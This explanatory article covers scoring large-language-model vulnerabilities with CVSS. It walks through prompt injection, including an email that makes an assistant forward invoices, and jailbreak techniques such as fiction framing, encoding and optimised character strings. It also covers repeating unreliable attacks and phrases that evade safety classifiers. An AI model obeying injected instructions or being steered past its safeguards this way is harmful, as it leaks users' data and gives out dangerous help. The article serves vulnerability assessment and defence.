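# Scoring nondeterministic AI vulnerabilities with CVSS

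## How CVSS produces a score and why AI attacks strain it

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of security flaws in software, hardware and firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit, owns and maintains it, and released the current version, 4.0, on 1 November 2023. Most readers see the scores in vendors' security notices or in CVE records, which are public entries that each identify one vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds its own scores to those records. Organisations with more unpatched flaws than they can handle use the scores to help decide what to fix first.

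A CVSS score describes severity, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns against treating it as a measure of risk. Risk also depends on who is likely to attack and what a particular organisation could lose.

Security teams now also use CVSS to score attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These attacks fit the CVSS scoring method poorly because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, its success can depend on the surrounding text, and some of the harm it does involves no breach of any computer.

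### Metrics and vectors

To score a flaw, an analyst picks values for a set of metrics. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), divides these metrics into four groups. The Base group covers the properties of the flaw that stay constant over time and wherever the software runs. The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether attackers already use the flaw or have public code for it. The Environmental group lets an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, for example because the affected machine has no internet connection or because the business cannot run without it. The Supplemental group adds information and never changes the score.

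Vendors and NVD normally fill in only the Base metrics and leave the Threat and Environmental values to the organisations that run the software. FIRST therefore wants each published score to carry a label showing which metrics it uses, ranging from CVSS-B for Base alone to CVSS-BTE for Base, Threat and Environmental together. Most published scores are CVSS-B. Five of the eleven Base metrics describe how an attacker exploits the flaw, and the other six describe the damage.

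| Base metric | Values, most severe first | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | How far away the attacker can be |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low, High | Whether the attacker must get past defences that hinder the exploit |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None, Present | Whether the exploit depends on particular conditions in the target |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None, Low, High | The access that the attacker needs beforehand |
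| User Interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | What some other person must do for the attack to work |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system (VC) | High, Low, None | Disclosure of information |
| Integrity, vulnerable system (VI) | High, Low, None | Unauthorised changes to data |
| Availability, vulnerable system (VA) | High, Low, None | Loss of service |
| The same three for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | High, Low, None | Damage beyond the system that contains the flaw |

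A subsequent system is any harmed system other than the one that contains the vulnerability. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the host computer, the host is a subsequent system.

The analyst records these choices in a vector string, a line of abbreviations in a fixed order. For example, AV:N means that the Attack Vector is Network. The string must include all eleven Base metrics. If it omits Exploit Maturity, or the metrics for how much the organisation depends on the system, the calculation uses their worst-case values.

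### From vector to number

Earlier versions of CVSS gave each metric value a weight and ran the weights through an equation. For version 4.0 FIRST turned to a ranking by experts. The metrics that affect the score allow some 15 million combinations, far too many for volunteers to rank, so FIRST bundled the metrics and gave each bundle a few levels:

- AV, PR and UI have three levels. The top one is for attacks over a network that need neither privileges nor another person's help.
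- AC and AT have two levels: AC Low with AT None, and everything else.
- Exploit Maturity has three levels.
- Damage to subsequent systems has three levels. The top one is for physical injury to people, which only an Environmental metric can bring into the score.
- Damage to the vulnerable system has three levels and its importance to the organisation two. These overlap, and together they allow five combinations.

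Multiplying 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 gives 270 sets, which FIRST calls MacroVectors.

The user guide to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) explains how the standard's working group put these sets in order. Experts compared the sets in pairs and judged which was more severe. The group then ranked the sets from these comparisons using Elo, the algorithm that rates chess players from their match results. To set the boundaries between severity bands, it averaged the boundaries chosen by five of its more than thirty members. Finally, a clustering procedure merged neighbouring sets until they fitted the scores available in each band.

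CVSS scores fall into five bands: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). An assessment can give the band without a number. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, models the MacroVectors as a decision table that returns only the band.

To get the number, a calculator finds the MacroVector to which a vector belongs and reads its score, S, from a lookup table. That score belongs to the most severe vector in the set. Milder members of the set lose a little:

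score = S − mean of [(S − S′) × d / D]

The mean runs over the bundles of metrics. For each bundle, S′ is the score of the MacroVector one level down, d is the number of steps between the vector and the most severe one in its set, and D is the largest number of steps possible. If S′ is 0.9 below S and the vector is one step down out of a possible three, the bundle contributes a value of 0.3 to the mean. A bundle already at its lowest level has no S′ and is left out of the mean. The calculator rounds the result to one decimal place.

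A CVSS score is therefore a position in a ranking of expert judgements. A score of 8.0 does not mean a flaw is twice as bad as one that scores 4.0, and the calculation does not include the chance that an attack will succeed. The ranking is also coarser than the figure of 15 million suggests. When only the Base metrics are filled in, the default values for the other metrics limit the possible results to 36 of the 270 sets.

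### An ordinary flaw, decoded

In June 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, disclosed a flaw in Trade Energy, Nemon's management suite for electricity and gas suppliers. The flaw is an SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for ordinary data and the program passes them to the database, which executes them. The vector in INCIBE's *SQL injection in Nemon products* (2026) starts with five metrics for how the attack works, `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`, and ends with six for the damage, `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`.

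The vulnerability is in the field for the second login code, which anyone can reach without logging in, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10731* (2026). An attacker can exploit it from anywhere on the internet (AV:N) without getting past any defence (AC:L), relying on special conditions (AT:N), having an account (PR:N) or waiting for anyone to click on anything (UI:N). VC, VI and VA are all High because a successful attacker can explore the database, create privileged users, alter or delete critical information, and put the service out of action. The last three metrics are None because the damage stays inside the product. FIRST advises analysts to count a web application and its database as one system where the two share credentials.

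The score is 9.3, Critical. Every bundle is at its highest level except the one for damage to subsequent systems, which is at its lowest. Citrix's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025), the record for a flaw nicknamed CitrixBleed 2, has the same vector except that SC, SI and SA are Low instead of None. It also scores 9.3, because both vectors fall in the same MacroVector and the difference between Low and None doesn't affect the score when the bundle for subsequent systems is at its lowest level.

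Nemon's flaw is easy to score because sending the same malicious string to the same version of the software should produce the same result each time. An analyst who has reproduced the attack once knows nearly everything needed to fill in the vector.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives its input as one stream of text, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files the application adds. Nothing in the model's design strictly separates the text it should follow from the text it should only process. Prompt injection exploits this with input text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

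Suppose an assistant summarises a user's inbox, and one email contains a line telling it to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction and the application allows it to send mail, the assistant sends the invoices without the attacker ever logging in to anything. Security researchers call this an indirect injection because the text arrives inside material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the prompt.

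Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar attack. A programmer can permanently fix an SQL injection vulnerability by sending the database its commands and data separately, but language models offer no such separation. Developers reduce the share of attacks that succeed by training models to prioritize the system prompt and by filtering suspicious text, but neither measure guarantees that a given attack will fail.

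A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards against harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse to help with things like malware or poisons. People have got round these refusals by presenting the request as fiction, putting it in code, spreading it over a long and innocent-looking conversation, or adding a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. The attacker is usually the user, who wants the answer itself. An attack can also combine a jailbreak with prompt injection, as when an injected email contains a jailbreak to get the model past a refusal.

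### Why the same attack gives different results

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. T is the temperature, which an application's developer can often set. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token.

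A toy example shows how temperature can affect an attack. Suppose a harmful request leaves only two possible first tokens, one that opens a refusal, with z = 5, and one that opens a compliant answer, with z = 1. The model starts to comply in 0.03% of runs at temperature 0.5, 1.8% at temperature 1, and 11.9% at temperature 2. The first token matters because each later token depends on the ones before it, and a reply that has begun to comply tends to go on complying.

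Output is often not repeatable even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and a busy server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, those digits determine which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply can then be completely different.

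Context adds another source of variation by changing the model's input. The same malicious email can arrive in different inboxes, under different system prompts, after short or long conversations, and with different tools available to the model. Providers also update models and filters, sometimes without renaming them. An attack that works nearly half the time in one product may never work in another built on the same model.

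### Attack success rate

Researchers usually summarise this behaviour with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. A rate of 2% means little without the model version, temperature, system prompt, attack goals tested, number of attempts per goal, and rule for judging success.

A low rate per attempt can still mean near-certain success for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

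1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, an attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and is almost sure to succeed within 300. A short script can send that many in minutes if nobody limits the number of requests.

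The same arithmetic makes reports harder to confirm. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, an analyst who tries it twenty times has about a 67% chance of seeing no successes. Even after a hundred tries, that chance is still 13%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose testers try an attack on many harmful requests and report an average success rate of 2%, but the attack always works on 2% of the requests and never on the rest. Repeating it on the same request then doesn't help, and the chance of success on a randomly chosen request stays at 2% however large k becomes. In general, if the success rate varies between targets, putting the average into the formula overstates how much repetition helps against a randomly chosen target. Real attackers may also do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure and change the wording, or worse if the provider notices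 and closes the account.

With an indirect injection, the attacker may get only one attempt per victim, when the victim's assistant reads the email. The number of victims then takes the place of k. An email with a 2% success rate sent to 10,000 inboxes would compromise about 200 of them, while each inbox owner faces a 2% chance of compromise.

### Chance, context and kinds of harm

CVSS has no field for a success rate. FIRST associates Low Attack Complexity with success that the attacker can expect to repeat, and excludes the number of attempts from that metric. An exploit that has to win a race against the target's timing, and so may need several launches, comes under Attack Requirements. A prompt injection that works 2% of the time has similar odds, but its failures may well come from a defence that the developer trained into the model, and defences belong under Attack Complexity. Exploit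 Maturity doesn't capture the success rate either, because it measures how likely attackers are to try, not how likely an attempt is to succeed. For damage, FIRST tells analysts to record an outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve, and an analyst who assumes a single attempt will be confident of much less than one who assumes 300.

Context complicates scoring because Base metrics are supposed to hold wherever the software runs. When a flaw appears only in certain configurations, FIRST tells analysts to assume that the target is configured that way. This works well for a setting that is either on or off. But a language model's "configuration" includes the system prompt and everything said so far, and an analyst who assumes the most favourable conversation for the attacker can make nearly any attack look reliable. The damage also depends on context, since the same model can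 sit in a chat window with no tools or in an agent that reads mail and makes payments. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a shared library, which many programs build in. FIRST advises analysts to score a library for the reasonable worst case, document their assumptions, and rescore it for each product that uses it. That advice carries over to models fairly well, but it requires a separate assessment for every application.

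The harder problem with jailbreaks is that their harm can fall outside the CVSS impact metrics, which cover only confidentiality, integrity and availability. Many prompt injections do fit these metrics. Leaking invoices from a mailbox is a loss of confidentiality, and an agent deleting files is a loss of integrity. Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, therefore considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings, though not for questions of AI safety. If a jailbroken model explains to its user how to make a nerve agent, no protected data has leaked, nobody has altered a file, and the service is running normally. On a literal reading, all six impact metrics are None and the score is 0.0. NVD does not assess vectors without any impact, because it holds that a flaw that harms neither confidentiality, integrity nor availability should not have a CVE record.

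## The case for using CVSS as it stands

The simplest way to score prompt injection is to use CVSS unchanged. On this view, a severity score should describe the effects of a successful attack and exclude the chance of success. Organisations can consider that chance afterwards, using other metrics and tools. Vendors already score prompt injections this way, and their public records show the method's strengths and limits.

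### Success as an assumption

FIRST defines the CVSS impact metrics as describing the direct consequence of a successful exploit. It also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw and much about the target, including its default defences. An analyst who follows these rules assumes the attack has worked and rates how bad the result is.

Analysts should score a reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* (January 2026) emphasizes "reasonable". The analyst should picture a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits the way people typically deploy the product. For an assistant that reads email, that might be the loss of an ordinary company mailbox, not one at a spy agency.

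CVSS ignores the likelihood of exploitation for every other flaw. According to the guide, only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits, yet a Base score assumes that attackers have a working one. An SQL injection scored 9.3 keeps that score even if nobody ever exploits it. It is hard to see why a prompt injection should score lower because of likelihood.

Microsoft also classifies AI flaws mainly by their consequences. When it added AI categories to its list of vulnerability types, Microsoft (2023) stated that the ability to inject part of a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The classification depends on what the injected text can cause. In its severity guidelines for AI systems, Microsoft likewise bases ratings on security impact, although it also considers ease of exploitation.

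The impact of an AI vulnerability is often one that CVSS already covers. *Trust No AI* (2024) sorts real prompt injections by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In one case from February 2024, a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide what it found in a link. If the user clicked the link, the information went to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. An analyst can score this with existing metrics as a loss of confidentiality that requires the user to click.

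### Adjusting for likelihood and context

Organisations that run the software can then adjust the Base score. The Exploit Maturity metric lowers it if nobody has reported an attack. Environmental metrics let an organisation replace any value in the vendor's vector with one that fits its own set-up. They also let it record how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause on a particular machine. FIRST's guide gives the example of a cafeteria's digital menu, where losing any of the three would matter little.

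The guide includes a worked example of a network device flaw that has the same Base vector as the Nemon flaw. The changes in this table are cumulative from top to bottom.

| What the organisation knows | Metric it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the vendor's vector | None | 9.3 |
| A firewall protects the device | Modified Attack Vector, to Adjacent | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system recognises the attack | Modified Attack Complexity, to High | 7.7 |
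| The device is not always running | Modified Attack Requirements, to Present | 7.7 |
| Only administrators have access | Modified Privileges Required, to High | 7.3 |
| Exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack | Exploit Maturity, to Proof-of-Concept | 6.4 |

The device's running hours don't change the score because CVSS groups Attack Complexity (AC) and Attack Requirements (AT) into a single set with only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the vector to the lower one. If the organisation can also limit the damage and no exploit code is public, the guide's score for the same flaw falls to 0.1.

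An organisation could treat a prompt injection in the same way. Suppose it puts its assistant behind a filter that catches most malicious text. Under the guide, Modified Attack Complexity covers controls that make exploitation unreliable, so the organisation could set that metric to High once it has tested the filter. If the assistant can only read public documents, it could also set the Confidentiality Requirement to Low.

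But the filter would barely lower the score. The score in the guide's example drops to 7.7 partly because of the firewall. An assistant that reads email from strangers can be attacked from anywhere on the internet, so its Attack Vector stays at Network, and changing Attack Complexity then lowers the score only from 9.3 to 9.2. Attack Complexity also has just two values, so a filter that stops half of all attacks counts the same as one that stops 99.9%.

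A further, practical objection is that many organisations never fill in these metrics. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* quotes a warning that organisations without the manpower to add the data will use the supplier's score. FIRST's Dugal answers in the same article that an organisation can assess its systems once and apply the result to every score it receives. That answer is fair for a firewall, which blocks many different attacks in the same way, but weaker for a prompt filter, which the organisation would have to retest on each new attack.

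### Two scores for EchoLeak

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the parts of the attack fit together. The attacker emails someone whose organisation uses Copilot. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions in it. It collects data from the organisation's other files and messages and puts it into a web request that the attacker can observe. The researchers showed this in a controlled test. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers.

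Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak with CVSS 3.1, the previous version of the standard. Both vectors appear in the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Version 3.1 has no Attack Requirements metric and only one set of damage metrics. Its Scope metric records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, while version 4.0 covers this with its metrics for subsequent systems.

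| CVSS 3.1 metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Microsoft and NVD agree on how the attack works. The attacker needs only to send an email, has no defence to get past, needs no account and doesn't need the victim to do anything. In version 3.1 these four values give an exploitability score of 3.89 before rounding for both vectors, so the difference between their overall scores comes entirely from how they rate the damage.

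For NVD's vector the damage score is 6.42 × 0.56, where 0.56 is the weight for a High loss of confidentiality. Adding the exploitability score and rounding up to one decimal place gives the total:

6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89 = 7.48, which becomes 7.5

Microsoft's vector adds a Low loss of integrity, with a weight of 0.22. The formula combines the two losses into a single figure, 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22) = 0.657. Because Scope is Changed, a different equation then turns this figure into a damage score of 4.72, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

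1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.30

Scope accounts for more of the difference in scores than integrity does. If NVD had changed only Scope, its score would have risen from 7.5 to 8.6. Adding the Low loss of integrity accounts for the rest.

The record contains no reasons for either choice. Microsoft may have treated the emails and files that Copilot fetched as belonging to other systems, while NVD may have counted Copilot and everything it can read as one system. The integrity value is harder to explain, since the record's one-sentence description covers only information disclosure. Microsoft may have been thinking of the attacker's control over what Copilot writes.

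The disagreement between Microsoft and NVD is fairly reassuring for someone who wants to keep CVSS unchanged. They differed over where one system ends and another begins, a question that also comes up with ordinary software. The attack's nondeterminism played no visible part. The record contains no success rate, and both vectors would be the same whether the attack worked on every email or on one in a hundred.

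Microsoft also filled in the optional metrics for factors that change over time, recording that no exploit code was known to work, that an official fix existed and that the report was confirmed. In version 3.1, these values multiply the score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, which would lower it from 9.3 to 8.1. Version 4.0 keeps only the first metric, renamed Exploit Maturity.

Estimates of likelihood have changed since then, while the Base score has not. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the chance of someone exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for EchoLeak was 0.13% in early July 2025, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and 7.2% by 16 November 2026, according to GCVE. FIRST intends severity to have a fixed number and threat a changing one. But EPSS doesn't estimate what share of attempts would succeed.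 Its estimate for EchoLeak also rose after Microsoft had fixed the service for everyone, so it is not much use to a Copilot customer.

### Prompt injections scored in 2026

Vendors still score such flaws the same way. The table shows four from 2026, two in Microsoft products and two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Microsoft scores use CVSS 3.1 and the Claude Code scores use 4.0. In all four vectors, the attacker works over a network, needs no privileges and does no damage beyond the vulnerable system, so the table gives only the metrics that vary.

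| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Attack Complexity | Attack Requirements | User Interaction | Damage rated High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, February (CVE-2026-25722) | Create or change files in protected folders | Low | Present | Passive | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | 7.7 |
| SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June (CVE-2026-42824) | Steal emails, files and login codes | Low | Not in version 3.1 | Required | Confidentiality only | 6.5 |
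| Claude Code, June (CVE-2026-54316) | Extract files and command output | Low | Present | Passive | Confidentiality only | 6.0 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, September (CVE-2026-81380) | Extract data from a programmer's machine | High | Not in version 3.1 | Required | Confidentiality only | 5.3 |

SearchLeak combined prompt injection with flaws in web software, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Because of that click, SearchLeak's vector sets User Interaction to Required (UI:R), which is its main difference from EchoLeak's. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that NVD gave the flaw 7.5. The vector in STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) also produces 7.5 and differs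 from Microsoft's only in setting User Interaction to None, which seems inconsistent with an attack that starts with a click.

Neither Microsoft's record of SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), nor MITRE's official record of the June flaw, *Claude Code* (2026), contains a success rate. The closest is a statement in the Claude Code record that "reliably exploiting" the flaw required the ability to get untrusted content to the model. That condition may be why Attack Requirements is set to Present, but it doesn't show how often the attack works once the content is there.

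The Claude Code flaws also support a stronger argument for leaving CVSS alone, because in both cases the mistake was in conventional code around the model. The June flaw came from an overly permissive list of pre-approved websites, which let the agent contact attacker-controlled pages without asking the user. The February flaw came from a faulty check on changes of directory, according to OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Directory Change Bypasses Write Protection* (2026). Prompt injection was a way to reach these mistakes. Once the model issued the wrong command, the surrounding software failed in the same way every time, and Anthropic could repair it with an update. An analyst can score such a flaw much as they would an SQL injection.

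This argument doesn't cover every case. Some assistants have legitimate permission to read private files and send messages, and an attacker only has to persuade the model to misuse that permission. There may then be no faulty check to repair, and the analyst is mostly scoring the model's behaviour.

Microsoft's own ratings also pose a problem for the defence. Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical on its in-house scale, though its CVSS score of 6.5 is only Medium. STAR Labs lists a Copilot flaw from March 2026 with the same label and a score of 5.3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81380* (2026) also lists a score of 5.3 for the September flaw in GitHub Copilot, but the patching company Action1, in its own *CVE-2026-81380*, advises customers to install the fix the same day. A defender of CVSS can answer that urgency and severity are different. That answer works for Action1's advice but less well for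 Microsoft's label, which is itself a severity rating.

### One number for reliable and unreliable attacks

The most obvious drawback of leaving CVSS unchanged is that two attacks can have the same Base score even if one works every time and the other works once in a thousand attempts. A security team with time to address only one can't use the score to decide which.

Defenders of the current CVSS argue that a low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying, and that a reasonable worst case should include repeated attempts. They add that CVSS already covers exploits that depend on winning a race condition, without requiring a success rate. They also argue that a success rate would make a poor Base metric because it can differ widely between products built on the same model.

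The strongest of these arguments is that success rates vary between products, so a published rate could mislead. The argument that attackers can repeat an attack is weaker, since an attacker who sends one email to one victim may get only one try. The comparison with unexploited SQL injections is also incomplete. The Base metrics are supposed to describe the flaw, and a success rate of 0.1% is partly a property of the flaw, while the existence of exploit code depends on what attackers have done.

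The other metrics don't close that gap. FIRST notes that exploit code may mature until it works consistently, but the Exploit Maturity values don't measure how consistently it works. The highest value, Attacked, applies as soon as someone reports an attempt, whether or not it succeeded. A vendor could still inform readers of the success rate and test conditions in the text of the CVE record without changing the score.

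### A fixed score for a changing model

The other drawback is that a score is meant to stay constant, but a vendor may update the model a week after publishing the score, and the attack may then stop working or start working more often.

CVSS works well for software that changes between numbered versions, because FIRST allows several Base scores for one vulnerability when it affects different versions or platforms. The record of the June flaw in Claude Code lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163, so its score of 6.0 stays correct for those versions however much the product changes later.

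Hosted services are a harder case, because customers can't choose or even see the version. The EchoLeak record has only a dash in the version field. Defenders of CVSS can reply that a constant score does little harm here, since the vendor fixes the service for everyone at once. Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak when it published the record, and told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that the record was for transparency. When a flaw is fixed before its record is published, the score no longer helps anyone decide what to patch.

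That reply depends on the repair lasting through later model updates, and a product's version number may not identify the model behind it. When the security company Tenable reported a prompt injection in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025, Microsoft asked for screenshots or video of the attack. The timeline in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* shows that Tenable reproduced it in September with a recent version of Copilot Chat running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft decided in October that the behaviour fitted the product's intended design for trusted workspaces and so was not a vulnerability. A CVE record could also name both the product version and the model, but this helps only if the vendor renames the model with each update.

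## Translating attack success rates into CVSS metrics

A security team that wants an unreliable attack to score lower than a reliable one could set Attack Complexity (AC) to High or Attack Requirements (AT) to Present. Both metrics deal with obstacles that can make an exploit fail. The wording of their definitions gives this approach some support, but the change often has little effect on the score.

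### What the two metrics cover

Version 3.1 has a single metric for both kinds of obstacle, also called Attack Complexity. *Scoring Vulnerabilities using CVSS* (Georgiev, 2025) describes Low as covering attacks that an attacker can carry out at will, and High as covering those they can't. Its examples of High are tight race conditions and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker has to get onto the network path between two parties. Version 4.0 splits the metric in two by the reason for the obstacle.

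In CVSS v4.0, Attack Complexity (AC) covers security obstacles. FIRST defines it as the measurable actions an attacker must take to get around "existing built-in security-enhancing conditions" and obtain a working exploit. AC is Low if the attacker needs no such action and can expect repeatable success. It is High if the attacker must get past a security technique, which includes having to obtain a secret, such as an encryption key, separately for each target.

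Attack Requirements (AT) covers obstacles that arise from how the vulnerable system is deployed or runs, rather than from a deliberate defence. FIRST says these conditions "emerge naturally". AT is None if the attacker can expect to reach the flaw and run the exploit in all or most cases, and Present if success depends on particular conditions.

If the attacker does nothing about the obstacle, the attack "will always fail" under AC's definition, but under AT's it "may succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all". AT is the only exploitability metric whose definition allows for occasional success.

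### Race conditions and memory randomisation

Ordinary software has attacks that depend on luck too, and FIRST deals with two of them by name.

To exploit a race condition, an attacker has to act within a short gap in the target's timing. For example, a program might check that a user is allowed to open a file, then open it a moment later. An attacker who swaps the file between those steps makes the program open a different file, but most attempts miss the gap. FIRST sets AT to Present for such flaws because success depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control.

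The other precedent is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker can't tell in advance where an exploit should jump. FIRST rates AC as High in this case because the attacker needs an additional method to get past the defence. A common method is to use a second flaw that reveals an address. An attacker who has such a flaw may succeed every time, so a High AC doesn't imply an unreliable exploit.

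An attacker can also guess the layout. If there are 256 equally likely layouts, a blind guess works once in 256 tries on average, which doesn't fit FIRST's statement that the attack will always fail. FIRST seems to have written the definition with the deliberate bypass in mind.

FIRST gives no percentages for either precedent. A race condition that the attacker wins half the time and one that they win once in a million attempts both have AT set to Present.

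### Where prompt injection fits

For an attacker, prompt injection is much like a race condition, because they can send the same text repeatedly until it works. NCC Group's *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* makes this point about hacking exercises, where a payload that worked for a friend may fail for you and then succeed after several repeats. This fits the Attack Requirements (AT) metric because the randomness comes from the way the model generates text, and nobody added it to stop attacks.

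The comparison with ASLR is stronger when the developer has trained the model to resist injected instructions, because an attacker who rewords the payload to get around that training is taking the kind of measurable action that Attack Complexity (AC) covers.

In principle, an analyst could choose between the metrics by asking why the failed attempts failed. The obstacle is an accident of how the system runs if the model overlooked the malicious line in a long email, but a defence if the model recognised the line as an attack and ignored it. Either way, the output may be the same ordinary summary of the email. A vendor could compare the model with a version that wasn't trained to resist such attacks, but an outside researcher usually can't.

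A safety classifier is easier to place because it clearly exists for security. It is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks what looks like an attack. A classifier that the vendor ships with the product is a built-in defence and belongs under AC, while one that a customer adds belongs in the Environmental metrics.

An attack that succeeds more often can arguably have a higher Attack Complexity (AC). Suppose a classifier misses one plain, unmodified injection in ten. AC is arguably Low because the attacker does nothing to evade the classifier, though the lack of repeatable success counts against that value. Now suppose an attacker finds an odd phrase that gets past the classifier every time, in every customer's deployment. This attack is repeatable and needs no adjustment for each target, which suggests Low, but it depends on evading a defence, which suggests High. High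 seems the better reading, since FIRST lists the evasion of mitigations separately from secrets that differ by target.

Attack Complexity (AC) is therefore a poor substitute for a success rate. Attack Requirements (AT) is the more defensible metric for recording that an attack depends on chance, and an analyst can also use AC when the attacker had to work around a defence.

### Other metrics that might hold a success rate

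Exploit Maturity is less suitable than either. Its values don't measure how consistently an exploit works, and the organisations that fill it in are less likely than the vendor to have measured the success rate.

The supplemental metric Automatable is more relevant to a low success rate because it records whether attackers can reliably automate an attack across many targets, from reconnaissance to exploitation. FIRST doesn't explain whether an attack counts as automatable if a script can reliably send the exploit but the exploit itself is unreliable. Automatable also never affects the CVSS score.

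### How NVD applies Attack Complexity

NVD often gives a short reason when it disagrees with a vendor's CVSS 3.1 values. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for IBM Corporation as of 08/16/2025* (2025) and *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for IBM Corporation as of 09/06/2025* (2025) each compare NVD's values with IBM's for 40 flaws. Two flaws appear in both reports, so they cover 78 in total.

| IBM's value for AC | Flaws | NVD agreed | NVD changed it |
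|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33 | 4 | 29, to Low |
| Low | 45 | 42 | 3, to High |

NVD explained all 29 reductions by saying that its analyst had identified no race condition, no need for implementation-specific secrets and no man-in-the-middle attack. It explained all three increases with "Race Condition identified". This reason for a reduction also appears in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 08/13/2025* (2025), and in another case NVD raised AC to High because it had found a man-in-the-middle scenario.

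NVD's analysts seem to look for three specific conditions and choose Low if they find none. How often the exploit works isn't one of the three. These reports cover ordinary software from two companies, so they are only indirect evidence about AI flaws, but NVD's Low value for EchoLeak fits the pattern. If a vendor set AC to High because an injection works 10% of the time, NVD could easily change it to Low. In version 4.0 this checklist would be out of date, since race conditions and man-in-the-middle attacks now come under AT.

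Researchers have also given jailbreaks Low Attack Complexity (AC) values. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used three language models as assessors and lists CVSS 3.1 vectors for eight jailbreaks that need no access to the target model's internals. AC is Low in seven and High in one. Three of the eight listed scores don't match their vectors. For example, the jailbreak with High AC is listed at 5.4, but its vector gives 3.7.

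### Published thresholds

No standards body appears to have published a rule for converting a success rate into AC, AT or Exploit Maturity. The closest things to a threshold come from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injection in its Safety Bug Bounty only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold is not tied to a CVSS metric. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version but does not specify a rate.

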